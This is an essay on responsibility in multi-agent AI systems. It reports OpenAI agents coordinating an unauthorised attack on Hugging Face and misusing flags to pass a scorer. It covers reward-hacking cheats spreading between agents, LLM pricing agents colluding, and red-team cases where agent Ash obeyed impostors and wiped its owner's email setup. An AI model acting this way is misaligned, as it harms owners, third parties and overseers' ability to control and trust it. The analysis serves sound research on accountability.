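Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The game is difficult when the agents all react the same way. For example, if the total is 20 too low and every agent adds 5, the new total is 30 too high.

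One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the agents' individual guesses do so:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another. A positive S means the whole predicts its own future better than the sum of its parts does. The formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, so a negative S does not rule out synergy. For example, if ten identical agents and the group's error all carry the same bit, S is 1 − 10 = −9.

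Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents received only the rules in the first, the rules and an invented personality in the second, and also an instruction to think about what other agents might do in the third. After corrections for bias, the typical group scored above zero in all three. But only the instruction to think about others led to stable coordination, with agents settling into different, complementary roles. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

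Riedl's evidence for synergy was overwhelming when all 600 groups were combined, but only about 3.5% of groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance if there were no synergy. After an incident, an investigator normally has only one network to examine. Riedl also used a single simple task, and points out that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it arises even in basic models of contagion.

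Applying such measures to a large network would be harder still. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that researchers should call behaviour emergent only if the parts jointly carry information about the outcome that they do not carry separately. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more parts. Researchers can examine pairs instead, but 1,200 agents make about 719,000 pairs, and pairwise analysis would miss any synergy that needs three agents at once.

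Wijk and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This suggests synergy but does not establish it, because many agents can achieve more than one just by making more attempts. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and Riedl and Rosas note that cloned parts acting in step can supply only redundant information. But these copies did not act in step. They had different tasks and had made different discoveries, and some had become coordinators or recruiters.

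*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. As in human communities, activity was very unevenly distributed and attention to posts faded over time, but upvotes and the size of discussions were related differently. These similarities do not establish whether the agents acted autonomously. Any site that shows popular posts to more readers can produce very uneven attention without anyone planning it, and people secretly running accounts would also make the site look more human.

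### How much supervision was there?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on a five-level scale by the role left to the user, rather than classifying them as autonomous or not. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At each higher level, the user's role changes, first to a collaborator, then to a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver of important steps, and finally an observer who can watch and stop the agent. The level is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability, so a company can choose to supervise a very capable agent closely.

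Moltbook's owners ranged across the whole scale, from people who dictated posts to people who left a timer running. Some owners at the top level may not have been observing at all. Of 629 accounts Li classed as self-running early on, 474 posted nothing in the later period, and Li suspects many were experiments their owners abandoned. OpenAI's agents also worked at or near the top level, for days at a time. But the scale describes how much freedom people gave an agent, and OpenAI never meant these agents to contact one another.

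Another scale, the time horizon, measures what an agent can do alone. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Astral Codex Ten puts the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and suggests that this is why Moltbook's religions stalled, since an agent can write a manifesto in that time but can't build a church. Alexander expected agents to overcome this limit as horizons doubled every five months or so, though he noted that people dispute how far a figure based on programming tasks applies to other work. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept projects going for days, partly because new agents continued from the notes of earlier ones. A single agent's time horizon can therefore underestimate what a network can do when its agents pass work to one another.

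Neither scale measures choice. A payroll program that runs unattended every night would need only an observer, yet it chooses almost nothing.

### The tests applied to both networks

| Test | Moltbook | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: did a person prompt it? | Probably in many cases, but rarely provable for a given post; the site and the models' training also supplied topics | People set the tasks, but nobody asked for the attack; training may have encouraged agents to cooperate |
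| Adaptation: would it change if its consequences did? | Little response to other agents; response to changed rewards unknown | Strong signs, since agents switched projects when a new route opened, but no controlled experiment |
| Information: does the group do more than its members? | Weak indirect evidence: shallow exchanges and few lasting joint projects | Stronger indirect evidence: specialised roles and results beyond a single agent's reach |
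| Supervision: what role was left for people? | Anything from dictating each post to ignoring the agent | Observer, for days, with contact between agents that nobody had authorised |

On this evidence, Radanliev's description fits much of Moltbook, although "coordination" may be too strong a word for agents that hardly responded to one another. The description does not fit the break-in, where people's instructions do not explain what the agents did together.

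### Whether one label rules out the other

A single episode can contain both automated coordination and self-directed decision-making, which Radanliev presented as alternatives. OpenAI set the tasks, but the agents chose to work together and to attack another company. The coordinator that divided up their early research reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." The agents also settled on words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared systems. No person had written these rules, though they worked, if not always reliably.

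Riedl's experiment shows a similar mixture on a small scale. When a person added an instruction to think about what other agents might do, the groups became more stable and their members more specialised. The coordination was partly the result of this prompt, but nobody told any agent which role to take.

It is harder to say whether the OpenAI agents went beyond choosing means and adopted goals of their own. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, which seems to put the group's interests ahead of the assigned task. But many of them believed they were giving up very little, because they had already seen a flag that they obtained improperly and expected the scorer to reject them anyway. One recruiter told another agent that it had no score to lose and that the experiment could save hundreds. Still, an instruction to pass a test gives an agent no reason to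 help hundreds of others pass theirs. Training in teamwork or pressure from other agents might supply that reason.

The agents could therefore have chosen their methods autonomously while pursuing a distorted version of a goal that came from OpenAI. A network can cause serious harm without a purpose of its own, for example by attacking a company that nobody told it to attack.

### What each label does to blame

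Calling an agent autonomous can give its owner an excuse. The owner of the agent that started Moltbook's crustacean religion said that it had happened "while I slept". Another owner said that his agent had independently begun posting hundreds of comments meant to trick other agents into shutting down. Alexander doubted both accounts, and others had no good way to check them. Owners can benefit from such claims, because an agent that appears to act alone attracts attention and they can deny having told it to cause any trouble.

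Even when agents did act on their own, that excuses the people who deployed them less than it appears to. Someone who tells an agent to go viral and then leaves it running has decided to let it choose how. The same applies to a company that removes human approval from an agent's work. OpenAI did not choose the attack on Hugging Face, which may reduce its blame if the attack was hard to foresee. But it decided to run tens of thousands of agents for days, and agents had already misused the same package store in June. The agents' independence is a reason to ask what OpenAI had learned from that incident. Some laws already prevent a company from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

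"Automated" can mislead in the opposite direction. It suggests that an instruction explains the outcome, so an investigator may look only for that instruction. In the OpenAI case, the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw, and nothing in them suggested a message board, a coordinator or an attack on another company. Investigators found these only by reading the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. A company that thinks of its agents as automation may not keep such records, or may check only that each agent finished its job.

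The word can also put too much blame on whoever wrote a prompt. If an agent told to be provocative writes a call for human extinction, its owner should answer for giving a careless instruction to an unsupervised agent. That is a lesser fault than writing the call oneself, but treating the agent as a tool that only transcribes its owner's words would make the two seem the same.

The carrier that dropped the hospital's delivery could describe its scheduling agent as automated coordination or as autonomous AI, but it would owe the hospital an explanation in both cases, though for different decisions. If a manager wrote the rule that large priority orders displace other deliveries, the hospital can ask why the rule made no exception for medical supplies. If the agent worked out the rule while trying to fill the lorries, the hospital can ask who allowed it to drop a delivery without anyone's approval.

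## How interaction produces outcomes that no one chose

The carrier's agent dropped the hospital's delivery because several shops' requests together crossed a limit. Interaction can also cause harm in less obvious ways. Fast trading programs can react to one another until prices collapse, and sellers' agents can each learn that cutting prices isn't profitable. Agents can copy a teammate's cheating. An agent that takes requests from many people can end up working against its owner. Each of these weakens at least one of the conditions for blame: causal contribution, knowledge and control. But a network can also fail simply because someone built part of it badly.

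### Feedback in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The trading programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but the crash happened in a live market with detailed records.

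*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the US regulators' reconstruction. Prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The company used an automated program that aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

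This rule is risky because volume measures how often contracts change hands, which may not reflect how many people want to own them. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then trade contracts among themselves until volume reaches 100,000, the target rises to 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared.

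The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of the total, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from their levels a few minutes earlier.

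Feedback mainly weakens the condition of causal contribution. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous three days. An investigator looking for unusual behaviour would have found none in this group, although its ordinary behaviour helped speed up the selling. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

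### One trader's share of the crash

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which makes it look as though more people want to sell. According to the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the 2010 flash crash. Those orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the order book.

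Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. Prosecutors originally brought 22 counts against him. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge cited his cooperation with the government in sentencing him to a year of home detention.

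It is doubtful that he caused the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest fall, though their effect could have lasted if they had already driven buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether sell orders as far from the current price as his usually move the market, and found little or no effect. They conclude that he was probably not a but-for cause, meaning the crash would probably have happened without him. Even if he was one, they argue, nobody, including him, could have foreseen it. But they could not rule out that some trading program had reacted to his orders, because they had no access to the programs and nobody can rerun that day's trading.

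The court could punish Sarao without settling what caused the crash, because spoofing is an offence whether or not a crash follows. But courts can do this only when someone has broken a rule. The mutual fund company sold far more than Sarao did, but the regulators describe its sale as a hedge for shares it already owned.

### Sellers that learn not to compete

Pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week when both charge high prices and 6 when both charge low ones. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that week. But if its rival responds with three weeks of low prices, it earns 15 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 33 over the four weeks, instead of the 40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Sellers that learn this from experience will both keep their prices high.

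In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Each firm left its pricing to a Q-learning program, which tries different prices and estimates the long-term profit that each one brings in a given situation. The programs set prices repeatedly and could see what the others had charged. Given enough time, they learned to respond to a price cut with lower prices of their own, which they gradually raised again over several periods. This response, which nobody had programmed, supported the higher prices.

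These programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, add that later studies found that the result depends on how much the programs experiment and whether the firms use the same algorithm. The simulations therefore showed that programs could learn to avoid competition, but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in real markets.

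Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same kind of simulated market and told each agent, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The researchers did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars, or tell the agents that the competitor was a program. Pairs of agents still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. A later version of the study found the same result with the newer GPT-5.2.

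Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the two sellers earned almost as much as a single monopolist would have. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To test whether worry about price wars helped to cause the high prices, Fish and colleagues reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding such wars. The agent then charged substantially more.

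The number of sellers also affects prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22% with two patient language-model sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. The larger rise with three sellers than with two is odd, but the decline after that fits the usual expectation that coordination gets harder with more competitors. Agents that gave little weight to future profits priced competitively. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented coordination, whereas Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted when firms used different algorithms. The outcome may depend on which algorithms are paired.

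Bichler and colleagues chose a market in which high prices are especially hard to sustain because the goods are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. They tried 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms, and 25 ended at or near the competitive price. Language-model agents could keep prices high even in this market if they set a price every period after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. But when the agents read summaries and chose a spread of possible prices for 25 periods at a time, competition pushed prices down. The choice between these setups can therefore determine what customers pay, even if a firm makes it for technical reasons or to save on computing costs.

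All of these experiments are simulations. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study of real companies, by Adams and others, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Weaker competition could explain this, but so could a program's being better at finding what each customer will pay.

Parallel learning mainly weakens the condition of knowledge. A retailer that asks its agent for long-term profit has not asked for high prices, and each of the agent's decisions may look sensible. Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as such experiments accumulate. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The firm largely keeps control, since it can change its agent's instructions or its prices whenever it likes, whether or not competition law requires it to.

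### Cheating that spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents copy one another's cheating. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance, with a total of 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. OpenAI's agents had also faced unsolvable tasks, but they built their own message board, whereas Vaid decided what each agent could see.

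When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

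Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission was labelled. In networks without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap could arise if neighbours were working on the same, unusually tempting problem. But there was also a large effect in the smaller experiments, which changed only what agents saw.

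This is laboratory evidence, although companies do use these models. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

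Imitation affects all three conditions. A company that tests its agents one at a time may see a cheating rate of 7% and have little idea what they will do in a team. Rejecting bad work, its usual means of control, may still leave an example for other agents to follow. Causes also become harder to separate. For the main model, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate to 96% and three raised it to 100%. With three on the record, removing any one would have made almost no difference, so none of the three cheaters would look like a but-for cause of what followed.

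### Owners, strangers and conflicting requests

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program behind many Moltbook accounts, and had email, a chat server and their own virtual computers. They had owners but also took requests from other people.

In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, and after checking twice with the researcher, it wiped its owner's local email setup. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software. In another case, a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry got Ash to list 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then to hand over the text of nine.

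Strangers could also pose as an owner. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as its owner, deleted its own memory and settings files, and gave him administrative access.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, in a document that the researcher could edit at any time. He later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down, and Ash tried to. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. If Jarvis had harmed someone by following those rules, its owner would have had to answer for instructions from a person they might never have dealt with.

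Tasks that pass between agents can also continue after everyone has forgotten why they began. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. The request set no stopping point, and the agents kept going for at least nine days. They produced about as much text as a short novel and designed a system for coordinating agents. The exchange cost little.

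Conflicting requests mainly weaken control, since an owner can't reliably direct an agent that also obeys strangers. Owners still had some control. One researcher convinced an agent called Ash that it had to leave the server to make amends for publishing her name and her colleagues' names, but Ash agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it to. Contact between agents also sometimes helped. An agent called Doug refused a suspicious request and then warned another agent, Mira, which had complied, and the two agreed to be more careful.

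These results come from a live system in which the agents used real email and chat accounts, but it ran in a laboratory where people were trying to cause trouble. People also prompted most of what the agents did. The study shows that such failures are possible but does not estimate how common they are.

### Emergence or a design fault?

Calling an outcome emergent can suggest that nobody could have prevented it, so an investigator should first ask whether fixing one visibly faulty part would have been enough. In *Agents of Chaos*, much of the damage depended on unrestricted access to the agents' computers and on weak checks of who was giving orders. For example, one agent, Ash, was deceived by an impostor posing as its owner, and putting the owner's permanent user ID in Ash's instructions might have stopped this. Other weaknesses are harder to fix because a language model receives its instructions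 and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so a stranger's document can act as a command.

Sometimes a person is sustaining what looks like an interaction between agents alone. The owner of two agents, Ash and Flux, once thought they were stuck in an endless exchange and shut Flux down in a panic. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going.

Agents in Vaid's experiments cheated partly because of a design fault and partly because they interacted. In the first round of one experiment, 33% of team members cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read this sentence while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and did not read it. Better tests and more careful wording would have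 prevented much of this cheating. But a teammate's example had an additional effect, which a company could not have discovered by testing each agent separately.

The flash crash also had a faulty part, since the fund's program kept selling whatever the price. In a passage reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the regulators wrote that one large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, "especially if the automated execution algorithm does not take prices into account". A price limit might have prevented the crash or made it milder. A design fault is therefore more likely to be found with the fund than with the high-frequency traders, even though their trading made the fall worse.

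Emergence better explains the pricing experiments, because no part of the system needs to be defective. Each agent does what its owner asked and would lose money by competing harder, so any remedy may have to work on the network as a whole. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Alqithami (2025) simulated up to 100 agents under a monitoring system that adjusted their incentives when a harmful pattern appeared, and reports that it prevented collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested. One company could install such a system for its own agents, but installing it across competing sellers would require someone with authority over all of them.

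## Tracing an outcome back to particular agents

Someone has to establish which actions contributed to a harm, whether it comes from a faulty part or from agents that all work as intended. Investigators usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the hospital example, suppose three shops each requested space for 3 pallets. Removing any one request would have reduced the total from 9 to 6, below the 7 at which the carrier's agent drops the hospital's delivery, so each request is a but-for cause.

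Now suppose a fourth shop requests 3 pallets on the same morning. The total is 12, and removing any one request would leave 9, which is still enough to displace the delivery. None of the four requests therefore passes the but-for test, although each of the first three did before the fourth was added.

### Tests for joint causes

Legal scholars have a test for such cases, known as NESS, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. With four shops, the requests from shops A, B and C and the carrier's rule are together enough to displace the delivery. They would not be enough without A's request, so A's request is a cause. The same reasoning with other sets of three requests shows that those from B, C and D are also causes. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits the test to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on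 earlier work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Fumerton and Kress (2001) write in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's version. According to Wright (2021) in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, courts increasingly accept the test once they know about it.

Failures to act are harder to trace. Suppose the carrier could have stopped the lorry only if a dispatcher had noticed the total and a supervisor had then approved a change, but neither did anything. Each can say that acting alone would have achieved nothing. *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a defence of the NESS test, calls cases with several such omissions the most conceptually difficult. Such cases are likely to be common in agent networks, where companies often rely on several layers of review.

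Computer scientists have a more formal definition, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, that covers the same cases. An investigator first builds a model, which is a list of variables (such as whether each shop made a request) and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. An action then counts as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
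2. There is some arrangement of the other variables in which the outcome depends on the action. With the action left in place, the outcome must still occur in that arrangement, even if the events that link the two keep their actual values.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

With four shops, the arrangement is one in which another shop made no request. A's request is then decisive, so it is a cause.

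The second condition also covers cases where one action pre-empts another. Suppose two agents order the deletion of the same database, one second apart. The first order destroys the data, leaving nothing for the second to delete. By the but-for test, the first order is not a cause, because the second would have deleted the data anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the second order deleted nothing. The data would then have survived without the first order, so the first order is a cause. The second order is not a cause, because it deleted nothing.

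This result depends on the model. If the variables record only who sent an order and whether the data disappeared, the two agents look identical and both count as causes. To tell them apart, the model also needs a variable for whose order took effect. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. In practice, a company may be unable to build the better model because it logged its agents' commands but not their effects.

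Feedback loops, like those in the flash crash, are another difficulty because Halpern restricts the definition to models in which no variable can affect itself, even indirectly. An investigator can usually remove a loop by treating each message or trade as a separate variable, but a full model of this kind for the OpenAI agents' message board would be enormous.

### How decisive was each action?

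All these tests give a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extended the formal definition to give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

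In the hospital example, each request is decisive only if exactly three remain. With n shops (n ≥ 3), this means removing n − 3 other requests, so k = n − 3 and each shop's degree is 1/(n − 2).

| Shops | Pallets requested | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each shop's request | Degree of the carrier's agent's action | Sum of all degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
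| 10 | 30 | 7 | 1/8 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 300 | 97 | 1/98 | 1 | about 2.02 |

The carrier's agent stays at 1 because the delivery would have gone out if the agent had not applied the rule, however many shops there were. In a large network, it therefore makes sense to look first at whoever controls the point where many agents' actions come together. An exception for medical supplies in the carrier's rule would have saved the delivery every time, even though no shop among a hundred could have saved it alone.

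The Hugging Face break-in may have had a similar structure. The agents would probably have found one another even without the apparent culprit, the agent that founded the main message board. Wijk and colleagues found that others were already exchanging messages through a different part of the package store several hours before that agent founded the board, and agents had also left messages there in June. Nearly all of this contact depended on the store, which OpenAI had connected to every agent. A few agents later passed files through outside services, so closing the store might only have delayed contact.

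### Limits of the number

A court that wants to divide the hospital's loss needs another method, because degrees of responsibility are not shares of the loss. With three shops, four actions each have a degree of 1, so the total exceeds 1. The total also falls as more shops join, even though the harm is no smaller.

A high degree also does not imply fault. If the hospital's supplies would have arrived on a different lorry, the hospital's choice of lorry has a degree of 1 as well. An investigator needs a standard of conduct, such as a duty to protect medical deliveries, to explain why the carrier's rule deserves more scrutiny than the hospital's booking.

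The degree can change with small details of the model. Suppose one shop asks for 7 pallets and another for 3. The larger request is decisive by itself. If the larger shop's only alternative is to ask for nothing, the smaller request is not a cause, because 3 pallets alone would never displace the hospital. But if the larger shop could also have asked for 6 pallets, the smaller request would have been decisive in that case, so its degree is 1/2. Halpern discusses the same problem with voters who control blocks of votes and calls the definition "admittedly" naive. One alternative he mentions is 1/2ᵏ, which would give each of a hundred shops a degree of almost zero.

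Still, the measure matches people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which it was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways an action could become decisive.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately because the degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. A party's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If a shop thought it equally likely that two, three or four shops would make requests, and its degree of responsibility in those cases would be 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively, its degree of blame is 1/2. The calculation can use what the shop actually believed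 or what it should have believed, and lawyers may argue about which is appropriate.

### How well AI finds the failing agent

To use any of these definitions, an investigator has to know what happened. Reading the logs of even a small network is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it with AI. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating the failures. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own annotations, and the three settled these by discussion.

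The benchmark tests whether a method can find the earliest step at which correcting an agent's mistake would have turned the failure into a success. The best method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. A company that knows only which agent made the mistake may not know what to repair.

Scores have risen considerably since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models by simply asking them to find the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave an older model, GPT-4o, a more structured procedure called EMFA. The procedure works back from the visible failure through the steps that supplied information to it, selects up to four suspects, and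 asks the model whether fixing each one would have made the task succeed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the benchmark's two parts, one with long logs from a hand-built system and the other with shorter logs from automatically generated systems.

| Method | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
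| Reading the whole log at once, as reported by Liao and colleagues | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

Even the newer methods miss the right step in about half of the short logs and nearly two-thirds of the long ones. Small differences between the methods' scores mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested only 28 of these logs. If so, one more correct answer would raise a score by 3.6 percentage points.

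Some models' internal activity may contain information about a failure that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to identify the failing step. On the short logs, a small Qwen model found the step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, but a probe on the same model found it 47.6% of the time. They tested the probes only on small models, and Opus 5 does slightly better than that probe by answering directly. An outside investigator would also need access to a model's internals to use a probe.

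A more basic problem is that the benchmark allows only one culprit. In the four-shop case, changing any one shop's request would not have saved the delivery, so only the carrier's agent could be at fault under the benchmark's definition. With three shops, if their requests counted as mistakes, the definition would single out whichever shop asked first, although all three did the same thing. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets models name several steps that contributed to a failure, and requires them to explain what went wrong at each and what the agent should have done.

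Labelling one agent as the culprit also tends to leave out any other agent that should have caught the mistake. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the labelled culprit.

### Audita's four findings

Du and Chen designed the Audita system to assign responsibility to several parties at once and to make the records hard to dispute. Each agent signs its messages with a secret digital key so that others can check who sent them. Each message also includes its intended effect and a list of the earlier messages that prompted it. The system seals batches of messages so that later changes are detectable.

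After an incident, Audita discards any command that had no effect on the outcome, such as the second order to delete the database. It grades the rest with a modified version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which gives the same degrees as before in the hospital example. It then replays the incident without the suspected cause and checks whether the risk of harm falls. This is a stronger test than EMFA's, which relies only on a model's judgment of what would have happened.

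Audita's report has four separate findings, taken from the law of negligence. For the hospital, they would answer these questions:

- **Duty:** was the carrier's agent under any obligation to protect medical deliveries?
- **Breach:** did it violate that obligation?
- **Causation:** would the delivery have gone out if it had acted differently?
- **Harm:** what did the hospital lose?

An agent can therefore breach a duty without affecting the outcome, or cause a harm without breaching any duty. If nobody gave the carrier's agent a rule about medical supplies, Audita would classify the agent's action as decisive but not as culpable. The hospital might reasonably object that the carrier should have set such a rule. Findings of culpability often depend on the standard of conduct chosen. When Du and Chen changed that standard but kept the causes the same, the findings changed in 69.8% of incidents.

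Audita was tested on teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately introduced faults. The error score measures how far the reported degrees of responsibility are from the correct ones, so lower is better. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the right answers to the problems, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named the agent at fault. Of 145 failures, 138 had joint causes, usually because an agent that combined the others' answers failed to catch a mistake.

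The comparison favours Audita in two ways. Du and Chen calculated the "correct" degrees of responsibility from the same theory that Audita uses, so a judge that names only one agent was bound to lose points. The judge was also Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 much weaker than Opus 5. The Shapley value, which divides responsibility according to each agent's average contribution, scored 0.223, much closer to Audita's score.

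In 300 simulated robot incidents where nobody was at fault, Audita never named a culprit, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A company that relied on such a judge could punish people or replace agents after every accident, even when nobody was at fault.

### Audita's assumptions and its proved limit

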